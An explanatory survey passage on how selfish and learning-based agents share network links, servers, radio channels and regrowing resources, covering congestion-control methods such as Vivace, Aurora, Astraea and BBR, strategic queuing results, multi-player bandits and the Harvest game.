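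Vivace also needs a setting for how much random loss to tolerate, since wireless links lose packets even without congestion. A sender that tolerates a loss rate of p when alone on a link also tolerates much of the loss that competition causes. With t close to 1 and no delay term, the equilibrium loss rate is (pn − 1)/(n − 1) once n exceeds 1/p. If p is 5%, congestion causes no loss with up to 20 senders, 2.6% loss with 40 and 4.0% with 100, and the rate approaches 5% as more senders join.

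### When utility functions differ

The Vivace paper also shows how an operator could deliberately divide a link unequally. It uses a slightly different function, x − c · x · [1/(1 − L) − 1], and gives each sender its own penalty c. To produce the intended division, the operator sets each sender's c to the link's capacity divided by that sender's intended rate. For example, two senders with c = 2 each get half the link, without loss.

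A selfish sender can exploit the same setting. If one of those two senders lowers its c to 1, it gets 71% of the delivered data at equilibrium and the other gets 29%, with 14% of all packets lost. The proof of fairness therefore does not apply when users may choose their own utility functions. Bidding for link capacity deals with this by making users pay for a larger share.

Senders with identical functions can still converge slowly. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) started three Vivace senders 40 seconds apart on an emulated 100 Mbit/s link with a 120-millisecond round trip. The senders barely reached equal rates before the test ended. Raising the initial step size fixed this, but with a 12-millisecond round trip it made the rates swing so much that they hardly converged.

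### Aurora: training alone on a link

A Vivace sender learns while it sends. Aurora, which Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, introduced, does its learning beforehand in a simulator. A small neural network takes in the last ten measurement intervals, including how delay is changing and how many packets arrive, and adjusts the rate by up to 2.5% at a time. Its reward is

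10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent.

In each training run, a single sender used a simulated link. The neural network that set its rate learned to distinguish random loss, which does not depend on that rate, from loss caused by sending too fast. In tests with one sender, it filled links with more than 20 times the capacity of those in training. But it had no experience from which to learn to share, because in training there was no other sender to take the capacity it left unused or to lose out when it sped up.

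The reward would not teach sharing even if other senders were present. Suppose the buffer is full, so latency no longer changes with the sender's rate. Let x be the sender's rate, C the capacity and S the total rate. The reward, leaving out the constant latency term, is then

10 · x · C/S − 2000 · (1 − C/S)

This expression rises with x whenever the other senders' rates add up to more than 200 packets per second, or about 2.4 Mbit/s with full-size packets. A sender alone on the link loses reward by sending faster than the link can carry, but on a busy link each sender gains by sending faster, whatever its present share. Unlike Vivace's penalty, Aurora's loss penalty does not grow with the sender's own rate.

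*Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) reports that the rates of two Aurora senders did not settle when they were trained together. It attributes this to each sender's limited view of the network and to the other sender changing its behaviour as it learned. Jay and colleagues had warned that an Aurora sender trained against TCP might learn to cause packet loss on purpose, because TCP responds by slowing down and freeing capacity.

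Liao and colleagues tested the original Aurora with several senders on an 80 Mbit/s link with a large buffer. One sender captured the link and left the others with no bandwidth. They did not report Jain's index for this test. In *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) cite Liao and colleagues for an index below 0.5 with two Aurora senders, but the index cannot fall below 0.5 with only two senders.

### Astraea: training together

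Liao and colleagues designed Astraea to learn directly how to share a link. Two to five senders train together on an emulated link, using the same neural network and receiving the same global reward. The reward increases with total throughput and decreases with delay, loss, differences between the senders' rates, and fluctuations in each sender's rate.

The reward needs the term for unequal rates because a global reward for total throughput alone allows capture, as it did among Zhao and Dai's transmitters. Astraea uses the standard deviation of the rates instead of Jain's index, because the index hardly changes when rates are nearly equal. On a 100 Mbit/s link, a split of 60 and 40 still scores 0.96. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap, which gives the learners a stronger incentive to remove small differences.

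During training, a second network, called the critic, receives statistics from all the senders and estimates how much each action will contribute to future reward. This makes learning more stable while the other senders are also changing. After training, each sender runs without the critic and uses only its own measurements.

In the main test, three senders joined a 100 Mbit/s link at 40-second intervals.

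| Method | Average time to reach a fair rate (seconds) | Variation in rate afterwards (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Astraea | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| Orca | 1.50 | 5.5 |
| Vivace | 3.44 | 6.0 |

Astraea's average Jain's index, which equals 1 when all senders get the same throughput, was 0.991. The index stayed above 0.95 across links of 20 to 200 Mbit/s with round trips of 30 to 200 milliseconds, some outside the training range. It also stayed high in tests with up to 1,000 senders.

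Astraea works with so many senders because of how the trained network responds to delay. A slow sender keeps increasing its rate up to a higher delay than a fast one does. Senders in the same queue experience the same queueing delay, so at a given delay the fast ones slow down while the slow ones speed up, until their rates are equal. No sender needs a count of the others. Bandwidth was shared less evenly when round-trip times differed, because senders with short round trips received feedback sooner and gained some advantage.

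Astraea shows that learned senders can combine high throughput with nearly equal shares, but it does not show that selfish training produces this result, because one designer trained all the senders on a shared reward and then froze the neural network. Liao and colleagues advise against letting each sender continue to learn separately, since the senders might develop different rules and become unfair to one another.

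### Measuring harm to existing senders

New methods must also share links with older ones. Most computers use CUBIC, a version of TCP that cuts its rate after a loss and then increases it along a cubic curve. Liao and colleagues tested new methods by having one sender compete with several CUBIC senders on a 100 Mbit/s link. Aurora got 10 to 60 times the average CUBIC rate, Astraea stayed much closer to an equal share, and Vivace got less than CUBIC.

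Such ratios can mislead, because an old method may be slow even when it has a link to itself. Ranysha Ware and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, proposed measuring harm instead. For throughput,

harm = (throughput alone − throughput with the newcomer) / throughput alone

Suppose a CUBIC sender gets only 10 Mbit/s on an otherwise empty 100 Mbit/s link because of random losses. If a newcomer takes 90 Mbit/s and leaves the CUBIC sender with 8, Jain's index is 0.59, but the harm is only 0.2 because the newcomer mostly used capacity that CUBIC had left unused.

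Ware and colleagues suggest that a new method is acceptable if it harms senders using the old method no more than they harm one another. Two CUBIC senders that could each fill a link get half of it when they share, so each causes the other a harm of 0.5. A sender using a new method that took 80% of the link would cause a harm of 0.8, so that method would be unacceptable. The measure also works for delay. Its weakness is that the old method's behaviour is the standard, even if senders using that method share the link badly.

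The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards, takes a similar view in RFC 9743 (2025), its current guidance for new congestion control methods. It asks designers to consider whether a new method would harm other traffic more than existing standard methods do, including by adding delay and loss. Designers must also assess whether the method could starve other senders. A company can still deploy its own method on its servers without going through this process.

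### Trying to repair Aurora

Mbrice and Liu used both harm and Jain's index to test whether small changes could make Aurora share the link. Their university course report used a simplified simulator, and they trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

In the first set of tests, one Aurora sender started before another. Two unmodified senders scored 0.901 on Jain's index. Mbrice and Liu then replaced one of them with a modified version.

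| Modified sender | Jain's index | Modified (Mbit/s) | Unmodified (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for exceeding a fair share, weight 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Same penalty, weight 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Same penalty, weight 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Two extra measurements of competition | 0.863 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Loss penalty four times as high | 0.873 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss penalty eight times as high | 0.832 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

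No modified version scored higher than the unmodified pair. This comparison somewhat favors the unmodified pair, since two copies of the same network naturally behave more alike than two different networks. Even so, the sender with the strongest penalty for taking too much capacity took the most. Mbrice and Liu suggest that this sender learned to speed up while alone, when no penalty applied, and then kept its advantage, but they did not test this explanation. Total throughput barely changed, so the modifications mainly affected how the senders divided the capacity.

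Against CUBIC, unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput. Quadrupling the loss penalty reduced this to 5.2 times, while the penalty for exceeding a fair share, at weight 2, raised it to 13 times. The average harm to CUBIC from unmodified Aurora was only 24% of the throughput CUBIC had when alone, so CUBIC's throughput must have been far below Aurora's even before Aurora joined. Random losses on the simulated links may explain this. With the higher loss penalty, the average harm fell to 12%.

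### BBR and CUBIC

The most important contest between an old and a new method is between CUBIC and BBR, neither of which uses a trained network. Google introduced BBR in 2016 and uses it for services including YouTube. A BBR sender estimates the highest rate at which the path has recently delivered its data and the shortest recent round-trip time, then uses both to calculate how fast to send and how much unacknowledged data to allow (Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues, 2017, *BBR Congestion Control*). It does not treat every loss as a sign of congestion, so it can keep sending at a high rate where CUBIC slows down.

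Earlier measurements showed that a single BBR sender took about 40% of a link even against 16 senders that slow down after losses. If those 16 divide the rest equally, each gets 3.75%, less than a tenth of the BBR sender's share. In *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019), Ware and colleagues traced the fixed share to BBR's limit on unacknowledged data, which depends on the path and does not shrink as more competitors arrive.

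A selfish user would therefore switch to BBR, but the advantage does not last if everyone switches. Mishra, Tiu and Leong modelled this choice as a game in *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (2022). They estimated that BBR probably already carried more than 40% of the Internet's downstream traffic, and predicted that the Internet would settle on a mixture of BBR and CUBIC.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose ten senders share a link, and the BBR senders always take 40% of it between them. If one sender uses BBR, it gets 40% while each of the nine CUBIC senders gets 6.7%, so a CUBIC sender has a reason to switch to BBR. With four BBR senders, all ten get 10%. A CUBIC sender that then switched to BBR would get 8%, and a BBR sender that switched back to CUBIC would get 8.6%, so no sender gains by switching alone. In practice, the BBR senders' joint share depends on their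 number, the buffer size and the round-trip times. The prediction also assumes that users choose by throughput, although some may prefer BBR for its shorter delays.

Google has since revised BBR to respond more to packet loss. Zeynali and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Potential of BBRv3*, tested the third version on a laboratory network and found that it still often failed to share bandwidth evenly with CUBIC. Because buffers and traffic vary widely on the Internet, these results don't show how often ordinary users get less than an even share there.

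### Letting the router divide the link

All these methods leave the senders to divide the link. Under fair queueing, the router divides it by keeping a separate queue for each connection and serving the queues in turn, adjusting for packet size. A sender that exceeds its share fills only its own queue.

Suppose three senders transmit at 10, 60 and 200 Mbit/s over a 100 Mbit/s link. With a single queue that discards packets at random when full, they deliver about 4, 22 and 74 Mbit/s. With fair queueing, they deliver 10, 45 and 45 Mbit/s, which is the max-min fair allocation. If the third sender doubles its rate, it delivers about 85 Mbit/s through the single queue and the others deliver about 2 and 13, while the fair queueing allocation stays the same.

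*Making Greed Work in Networks* (Shenker, 1995) analyses how such rules affect selfish users. In the model, packets arrive at random at a router that can serve one packet per unit of time on average. Each user chooses a sending rate to balance throughput against the average number of its packets in the queue.

With a single first-in-first-out queue, a user with rate r has an average of r/(1 − S) packets waiting, where S is the total rate. Under a rule called Fair Share, which resembles fair queueing, the user with the lowest rate has the same average queue as if everyone sent at that rate. The router does this by giving priority to the part of each user's traffic up to the lowest rate, then to the part up to the next lowest, and so on.

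For example, suppose one user sends at 0.1 and another at 0.7. The lighter user has an average of 0.5 packets waiting in the single queue and 0.125 under Fair Share. If the heavier user raises its rate to 0.85, the lighter user's average rises to 2 packets in the single queue but stays at 0.125 under Fair Share.

The rule also changes what users choose. Suppose there are ten identical users, each of whom values its own throughput minus a tenth of its average queue. Solving for the equilibrium under each rule gives:

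| | Single queue | Fair Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total throughput | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Average packets waiting | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Total value to users | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Under Fair Share, the users reach the highest possible total value. In the single queue, they send more but wait so much longer that they lose over a third of this value. As more users join the single queue, the total value approaches zero, as in Gordon's fishery.

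Shenker proved that Fair Share always has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which no user would prefer another's combination of throughput and delay. A broad class of trial-and-error learners converges to this equilibrium, and a sophisticated learner cannot exploit simpler ones. Within a large class of rules that includes the ordinary single queue, only Fair Share guarantees these properties. One user's greed therefore cannot ruin the service of others under Fair Share. However, no rule in that class guarantees full efficiency when users have different preferences, so the outcome may still leave room for everyone to gain.

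Fair queueing also makes the link resemble the one Aurora trained on. Each sender has its own queue and is harmed mostly by its own excess traffic. The capacity available to it still changes as other senders come and go, and it can still waste capacity on earlier links by sending packets that the router will discard.

The main drawback of fair queuing is that routers have to tell connections apart and maintain many queues, which is harder on fast links with many connections. FQ-CoDel, a common version available in Linux and many home routers, reduces this work by sorting connections into a fixed number of queues, 1,024 by default. Connections in the same queue have to share its turn to send.

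Fair queueing also requires a rule for who gets a share. If each connection gets one, a user can still get more capacity by opening several. If each network address gets one, a household or office behind a single address may have to split what one person elsewhere gets alone. Fair queueing protects users from one another only when the router's queues correspond to the people or organisations meant to have equal shares.

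## Learners choosing among servers or channels

A sender on a single link decides only how fast to send. With several servers, it must also decide where to send, and selfish senders may crowd the fastest server and leave the other servers idle. Packets that fail to get through stay in the sender's queue, so failures in one round leave more packets to send in later rounds.

### Queues and servers

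Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, model this situation with n queues and m servers. In each time step:

1. Queue i receives a new packet with probability λᵢ.
2. Each queue that holds any packets sends its oldest one to a server of its choice.
3. Server j takes the oldest packet it has received and completes it with probability μⱼ.
4. All uncompleted packets return to their queues.

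A queue observes only its own success or failure. The system is stable if the expected number of waiting packets never exceeds some fixed limit. In an unstable system, throughput can stay below the arrival rate while delays grow without limit.

A central scheduler that knows all the rates can keep the system stable if, for every k, the k fastest servers together complete more packets per step than the k busiest queues receive. Otherwise, no scheduler can do so except in some trivial cases. Comparing total rates is not enough because a queue can use only one server at a time. A queue that receives 0.5 packets per step will grow without bound even if it has ten servers with a rate of 0.4 each. When the condition holds, the scheduler draws a random pairing of queues and servers in each step, with no two queues sharing a server, so that each queue clears packets faster than it receives them.

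### Why selfish queues need twice the capacity

Gaitonde and Tardos proved that no-regret learners also keep the system stable if the scheduler's condition still holds, with some room to spare, after every service rate is halved. The result assumes that, with high probability, each queue has low regret over long periods compared with always using the best single server.

If k queues still hold very old packets at the end of a long period, the proof pairs each with one of the k fastest servers. If a server could complete C packets in this period, and x of those it completed were very old, then C − x times it was ready to complete a packet but had received no very old one. The paired queue would have had priority there at those times. Since the queue has no regret, it must have cleared at least about C − x packets across all servers.

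The x's of all k servers add up to at most the number of very old packets cleared, and so do the queues' own clearances of C − x. So that number is at least half the combined capacity of the k fastest servers. If half that capacity exceeds the arrivals, the backlog tends to shrink when it is large, which keeps its average bounded.

A small example shows how queues can grow without limit when there is less capacity. Two queues each receive 0.51 packets per step, and the two servers have rates of 1 and 0.49. If both queues always use the fast server, each clears 0.5 packets per step. Switching to the slow server would clear only 0.49, so neither queue has any regret. But 1.02 packets arrive per step in total and only 1 leaves, so the backlog keeps growing while the slow server is idle. Jain's index is still 1 because the queues get equal service.

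Larger versions of this example show that the factor of 2 is the best possible. In one version, ten queues each receive 0.11 packets per step, and there is one server of rate 1 and nine of rate 0.09. When all ten queues use the fast server, each clears 0.10 packets per step, which is less than it receives but more than the 0.09 it would clear at a slow server. Backlogs therefore grow even though the total capacity is 1.65 times the arrivals, and this ratio approaches 2 as the number of queues grows.

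Learning algorithms do fall into this trap. *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems* (Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet, 2021) simulated four queues from the same family of examples. The queues used EXP3.P.1, a relative of the EXP3 algorithm tested on radio channels, and their backlogs kept growing.

### What age priority protects

The factor of 2 depends on servers taking the oldest packet first. If servers choose at random among the packets they receive, no fixed factor guarantees stability. Gaitonde and Tardos constructed systems in which selfish queues are unstable even though a scheduler could handle traffic heavier by a factor of order n^(1/3).

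In one example with a million queues, one busy queue receives 0.02 packets per step and each of the others receives 0.0001. One server has a rate of 0.5 and the rest have rates of 0.0099. In each step, the busy queue and 49 light ones use the fast server, while every other queue with a packet has a slow server to itself. Each of the 50 queues at the fast server succeeds with probability 0.5/50, or 0.01. A queue at a slow server succeeds with probability 0.0099, and its chances would be slightly lower if it switched to the fast server. No queue can improve its chances in that step, but the busy queue receives packets twice as fast as it clears them. A scheduler could keep this system stable with almost 25 times the traffic.

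Here many light queues together starve a busy one, although none of them captures the server. Age priority prevents this because the busy queue's packets soon become the oldest. The busy queue then wins every contest at the fast server and clears up to 0.5 packets per step, while the light queues gain less from the fast server and learn to use the slow ones. The rule favors whichever queue is furthest behind, without anyone having to measure its needs. It requires honest timestamps, since a selfish queue would gain by making its packets look older.

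### Looking further ahead

A no-regret learner judges each choice by its immediate success and ignores its effect on later rounds. In *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), Gaitonde and Tardos instead consider patient queues. Each queue chooses a fixed probability of using each server, aiming to minimise the long-run growth in the age of its oldest packet.

In the two-queue example, suppose queue A uses the slow server in 5% of steps and queue B always uses the fast one. They clear an average of 1.49 packets per step when they use different servers and 1 when they share the fast one. The overall average is 1.0245, just above the 1.02 that arrive, so the system is stable. Each visit to the slow server looks like a mistake at the time, but it helps A later, because B meanwhile clears its older packets and A then has priority more often when it returns to the fast server.

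Gaitonde and Tardos proved that every Nash equilibrium among patient queues is stable if capacity is more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times what a scheduler needs, though patient queues still need age priority. The worst case has n identical queues choosing uniformly at random among n identical servers. When n is large, about 1/e of the servers, or 37%, receive no packet in each step, which matches the share of empty slots in slotted ALOHA at its best sending rate. The other 63% must handle all the arrivals, so the required capacity factor is 1/0.632, or about 1.58.

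The theorem describes equilibria but not how queues would learn to reach one. Sentenac and colleagues tested a natural candidate for a learning goal, low policy regret, which takes into account how a different strategy would have changed the later state of the system. They constructed an example in which the queues have no policy regret but are unstable with a capacity factor just below 2. The queues rotate around the servers in step, sometimes in pairs, which leaves half the servers idle, and sometimes with one queue at each server. A queue that left the rotation would do worse overall because it would collide with others during the periods when each queue has its own server. The example is contrived, but it shows that having no policy regret is not enough to guarantee stability at that capacity.

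### Cooperative queues

Sentenac and colleagues therefore designed a cooperative algorithm, ADEQUA, which keeps the queues stable whenever a central scheduler could. The queues start with the same random seed, so they all draw the same random numbers, and they exchange no messages while the algorithm runs.

All the queues explore in some steps, which become rarer over time. They either test different servers to estimate service rates, or meet in pairs at a server to estimate one another's arrival rates from how often their packets compete. In the other steps, each queue uses its own estimates to calculate the schedule a central scheduler would follow, and uses the shared random number to choose which pairing of queues with servers to follow. Because the queues' estimates differ slightly, Sentenac and colleagues had to find a calculation in which small differences rarely lead to different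 pairings.

This removes the need for extra capacity but requires much more coordination. Each queue must know how many queues there are, have a unique rank, and start at the same time as the others. The proven limit on the backlog also grows exponentially with the square of the number of servers, although backlogs in the simulations were far smaller. *Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric bipartite queueing systems* (2022) criticises the poor scaling and the initial coordination, and proposes another algorithm for cooperative queues. When capacity was 2.1 times the arrival rate, selfish learners were also stable, and ADEQUA took longer to learn.

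### A buffer of one packet

Real servers can usually hold a few packets. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) models servers with buffers that hold one packet each. A server accepts a packet if its buffer is empty, then keeps trying to process it until it succeeds. Meanwhile, the queue that sent the packet sends its next one to another server.

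A queue that receives 0.5 packets per step cannot be stable with any number of unbuffered servers of rate 1/3. With buffers, two servers are enough if the queue alternates between them. Each server then has two chances to finish a packet before its next one arrives, and succeeds with probability 5/9. Abel and colleagues proved that no-regret queues with arrival rates below 1/2 are stable if total capacity is more than three times total arrivals, even if servers choose at random among the packets they receive. They also showed that a factor below 2 is not always enough.

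Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, found the exact factor. If no queue has an arrival rate above λmax, the system is stable when

λ₁ + … + λₙ < (1 − λmax)(μ₁ + … + μₘ)

The required factor is 1/(1 − λmax), which is 2 when the busiest queue receives 0.5 packets per step and 1.11 when it receives 0.1.

The main idea of the proof is to consider b, the fraction of time that the least busy server has a packet. The remaining 1 − b of the time, that server would accept a packet from any queue, so a backlogged queue with no regret must place at least 1 − b packets per step. If 1 − b is more than λmax, the longest queue shrinks. Otherwise b is at least 1 − λmax, so every server is busy at least that often, and together the servers clear more packets than arrive.

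This also explains why buffers can replace age priority. A slow server without a buffer rejects most packets even when it is idle, so the busy queue among a million had no better server to choose. With a buffer, an idle server always accepts a packet, and a busy queue can keep many slow servers working at once.

Even a single queue needs the extra capacity. Suppose a queue chooses at random among 100 servers, each with a rate of 0.01. It has no regret, because all the servers look equally good, but it finds an empty buffer in only 50.3% of steps. Visiting the servers in turn would raise this to 63.4%. Palma Foster and Tardos proved that a single no-regret learner always gets at least 77% of the best possible throughput.

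| Servers | Queues | Capacity factor that guarantees stability |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer, oldest packet first | No-regret learners | 2 |
| No buffer, oldest packet first | Patient, in equilibrium | 1.58 |
| No buffer, oldest packet first | Cooperative (ADEQUA) | Anything above 1 |
| No buffer, random choice | No-regret learners | No fixed factor |
| One-packet buffer, any priority | No-regret learners | 1/(1 − λmax) |

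The last row compares total capacity with total arrivals, whereas the others use the scheduler's condition for every k. All the factors are worst cases. Abel and colleagues simulated three equal queues that used EXP3 on buffered servers with rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The backlog grew steadily only when arrivals exceeded about 90% of capacity. At that load, each queue receives 0.36 packets per step, for which the formula requires a factor of 1.56, but about 1.1 was enough in the simulation.

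### Players choosing radio channels

Unlike a radio channel, a server that receives several packets can still complete one of them. Researchers study the choice among radio channels as a multi-player bandit, in which M players repeatedly choose among K ≥ M channels of unknown quality. A player alone on a channel earns a reward that depends on the channel's quality, and players who choose the same channel earn nothing. The group's regret is how much less it earns in total than it would have with one player on each of the M best channels.

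Many algorithms for this problem achieve low regret by assuming that everyone cooperates. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, describe several ways to exploit them:

- Some algorithms give each player one good channel permanently. A selfish player can rig the assignment or stop exploring early to claim the best one.
- In others, players share their estimates by colliding on purpose, with a collision standing for 1 and its absence for 0. A selfish player can send false estimates that make the best channel look bad.
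- Algorithms that protect against jammers abandon a channel under attack. A selfish player can pose as a jammer and keep that channel.

With three players and channel qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the total is 1.8 no matter who has the best channel, so these tricks need not reduce throughput. But the player on the best channel gets three times as much as the one on the worst. Boursier and Perchet conclude that a robust algorithm must give players equal rewards in practice, not just equal chances of getting the best channel.

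Their first algorithm does this by rotation. Players estimate how many others there are from how often they collide, obtain different ranks, and then move through the M best channels in a staggered order. In the example, each earns 0.6 per round. A player who stays on the best channel collides with each of the other two when their turns on it come, and so earns 0.9 only in every third round, or 0.3 on average.

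The other players keep returning because, in this version of the problem, they can see a channel's quality even when they collide. Boursier and Perchet proved that the group's regret and the most a player can gain by deviating both grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the possible gain per round approaches zero.

### When players see only their rewards

If players observe only their own rewards, no algorithm can guarantee both low regret and robustness to selfish players. Players can't distinguish a channel that a selfish player always occupies from one that never gives a reward. To have low regret, they must learn to avoid channels that never give a reward, so they also leave the best channel to a selfish player who always occupies it.

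Cooperative players can overcome the same lack of information. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) proves that their regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of rounds, even if an adversary sets the rewards in advance. An earlier conjecture put the minimum at the number of rounds raised to the power 2/3. The new algorithm is consistent with the impossibility result because it assumes that every player follows it.

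When players can observe both quality and collisions, Boursier and Perchet make communication robust to selfish players. A selfish player can interfere with a message by adding collisions, which turns a 0 into a 1, but cannot turn a 1 into a 0. The recipient therefore repeats each message to its sender, who can detect any change. If a player detects interference, all the players punish the whole group for the rest of the game, because they do not know who was responsible.

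The punishment has to target good channels. Suppose three players share channels with qualities of 0.9, 0.15 and 0.05, and each earns 0.37 by taking turns. If two players punish the third by choosing channels at random, the third can stay on the best channel and earn 0.40. If each of the two instead uses the best channel 57% of the time, the third earns at most 0.16. With at least three players, this threat supports a near-equilibrium with almost the same regret as central control. But carrying out the threat would hurt everyone, and the model assumes that players never mistake noise for a collision.

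### When players value channels differently

A channel may work well for one player and badly for another, depending on where each player is. Efficiency then conflicts with equilibrium. Suppose player A would earn 0.5 on channel 1 and 0.4 on channel 2, while player B would earn 0.9 and 0.1. The highest total is 1.3, with A on channel 2 and B on channel 1. But if A behaves as if its values were 1 and 0, an algorithm that maximises the total will give channel 1 to A. A's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the true total falls to 0.6.

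Boursier and Perchet used this kind of deception to prove that no algorithm can always approach the best total and also be a near-equilibrium. They therefore adopt a lower standard, random serial dictatorship, in which players choose their favourite remaining channel in a random order. This rule is strategy-proof, because a player who lies only gets a worse channel. In the example, the total is 0.6 if A chooses first and 1.3 if B does. The average is 0.95, so guaranteeing honesty this way loses 27% of the best total.

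The algorithm for this case has logarithmic regret against that standard, and it rotates the order of choice so that players gain nothing by manipulating their initial ranks. It is a near-equilibrium only if the players' values for each channel are fairly similar, because an effective punishment depends on the offender's values, and the other players don't know who the offender is.

Another standard is a stable matching. *Distributed Learning in Markovian Restless Bandits over Interference Graphs* (Didi and Cohen, 2025) applies it to radio cells that interfere only with their neighbours. An allocation is stable if no two neighbours share a channel and, whenever a cell would prefer another channel, a neighbour with a higher rate on that channel already occupies it. Finding the allocation with the highest total rate is NP-hard in such networks, so no known method solves every large case efficiently,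 but a stable allocation is easy to compute once the rates are known. The paper's algorithm learns the rates and approaches the stable allocation with logarithmic regret.

A stable allocation can still have lower throughput and be less fair than an unstable one. If A's rates on channels 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.8, and B's are 0.8 and 0.1, the only stable allocation puts A on channel 1 and B on channel 2, for a total of 1.0. Swapping them would raise the total to 1.6 and give each a rate of 0.8. The algorithm also assumes that cells follow its rules, but a selfish cell could gain by exaggerating its rate on a channel it wanted.

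### Paying players to share what they know

Selfish players may also explore too little or hide what they find. Li and Duan (2025), in *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, study far-sighted players who compete for channels. When players collide, one of them, chosen at random, still gets the reward. N cooperating players can divide the exploration and learn up to about N times faster. Li and Duan proved that the price of anarchy for selfish players is unbounded, and that no scheme based only on giving players information can fix this, because players can gain by misreporting their observations.

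The remedy combines channel recommendations with payments between players. It makes honest reporting worthwhile and achieves the best total, and the planner breaks even. But in this model each channel has the same average quality for every player, so the result does not resolve the conflict between A and B.

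## Harvesting a stock that regrows

Fish stocks, forests and pastures regrow from whatever their users leave behind, whereas a radio channel has the same capacity tomorrow however heavily agents use it today. An agent that takes too much now lowers everyone's later yield, including its own. If the agents take everything, nothing grows back and throughput falls to zero permanently.

### The Harvest game

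Researchers often test learning agents on this problem with Perolat and colleagues' version of a game called Harvest. Agents move around a grid and earn a reward for each apple they collect. At each step, an empty spot may grow a new apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
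| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

If agents pick an area bare, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

In an isolated patch of five spots, all within range of one another, three apples leave two empty spots, which together grow 0.10 apples per step on average. With four apples, the patch grows only 0.05 per step because just one spot is empty, and with two apples it grows 0.03. The best policy is to leave three apples and pick each new one, which yields about 100 apples over a game, compared with five from picking the patch bare.

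Whether a selfish agent lets the patch regrow depends on how many others use it. The agents in the experiment discount future rewards by 1% per step, so a steady yield of 0.10 apples per step is worth about 10 apples now. An agent alone on the patch prefers that to taking the last three apples at once. If four agents split the yield, each share is worth only 2.5 apples, and each agent does better by taking the last three apples before the others do.

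Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. A hit does not directly change either agent's reward, but the agent that was hit cannot collect apples while it is away, and the agent that fired has spent time aiming.

Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward per step, which is throughput.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the average gap between two agents' totals divided by twice the mean.
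- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking gives about 500, and a stock that runs out halfway gives about 250 or less.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning not removed by the beam.

Equality behaves much like Jain's index but is more sensitive to small gaps. A 60–40 split between two agents scores 0.90 on equality and 0.96 on Jain's index.

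### How learning first ruined the harvest

A single agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of independent learners went through three phases.

For about the first 900 games, the agents wandered almost at random and picked the apples they came across. The stock stayed healthy, and efficiency was close to its peak. Firing the beam didn't help the agents, so they stopped doing it.

Then they became good at finding apples. Between roughly game 900 and game 1,500, they stripped the map so quickly that by about step 500 of each game nothing was left to regrow. At the low point, all of them were worse off than when they had moved at random, collecting less than half as many apples per game.

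In the third phase, the agents learned that removing a rival from a nearly bare area leaves more apples for themselves. They began to fire when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original level. They recovered because some agents were always out of the game, which left fewer harvesting, and not because the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the stock before the end of the game.

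The agents also fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The average reward, however, was highest when seven agents did not use it.

### Keeping others out

To study territory, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others away and kept a healthy stock there. The other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. The agent with the beam collected more apples than they did, so exclusion produced a harvest that was both sustainable and unequal.

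In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. Inequality was high when each region had a single entrance, which one agent could guard, and low when regions had several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer.

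This outcome matches the prediction for the commons game with a single owner, where fixing overuse leads to capture. Here, though, nobody assigned the property. Selfish learners created it because the rules let them exclude one another. Perolat and colleagues point out that lobster fishers and participants in laboratory experiments have also divided a commons into territories.

### Making agents dislike inequality

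Another approach changes what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. An agent with reward r instead maximises

u = r − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which it is ahead)

where both averages run over all the other agents. The a term acts like envy and the b term like guilt. Because two agents rarely pick an apple in the same step, the comparison uses each agent's recent rewards, with older ones counting less.

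Suppose one of five agents has recently collected 10 apples and the others 2 each, and that a and b are both 0.5. The leader's next apple adds 1 to its reward but subtracts 0.5 for guilt. Each of the others gains 0.125 by stopping the leader from collecting that apple, since the leader is one of the four agents it compares itself with. The others therefore benefit directly from firing the beam at the leader, which a purely selfish agent never does.

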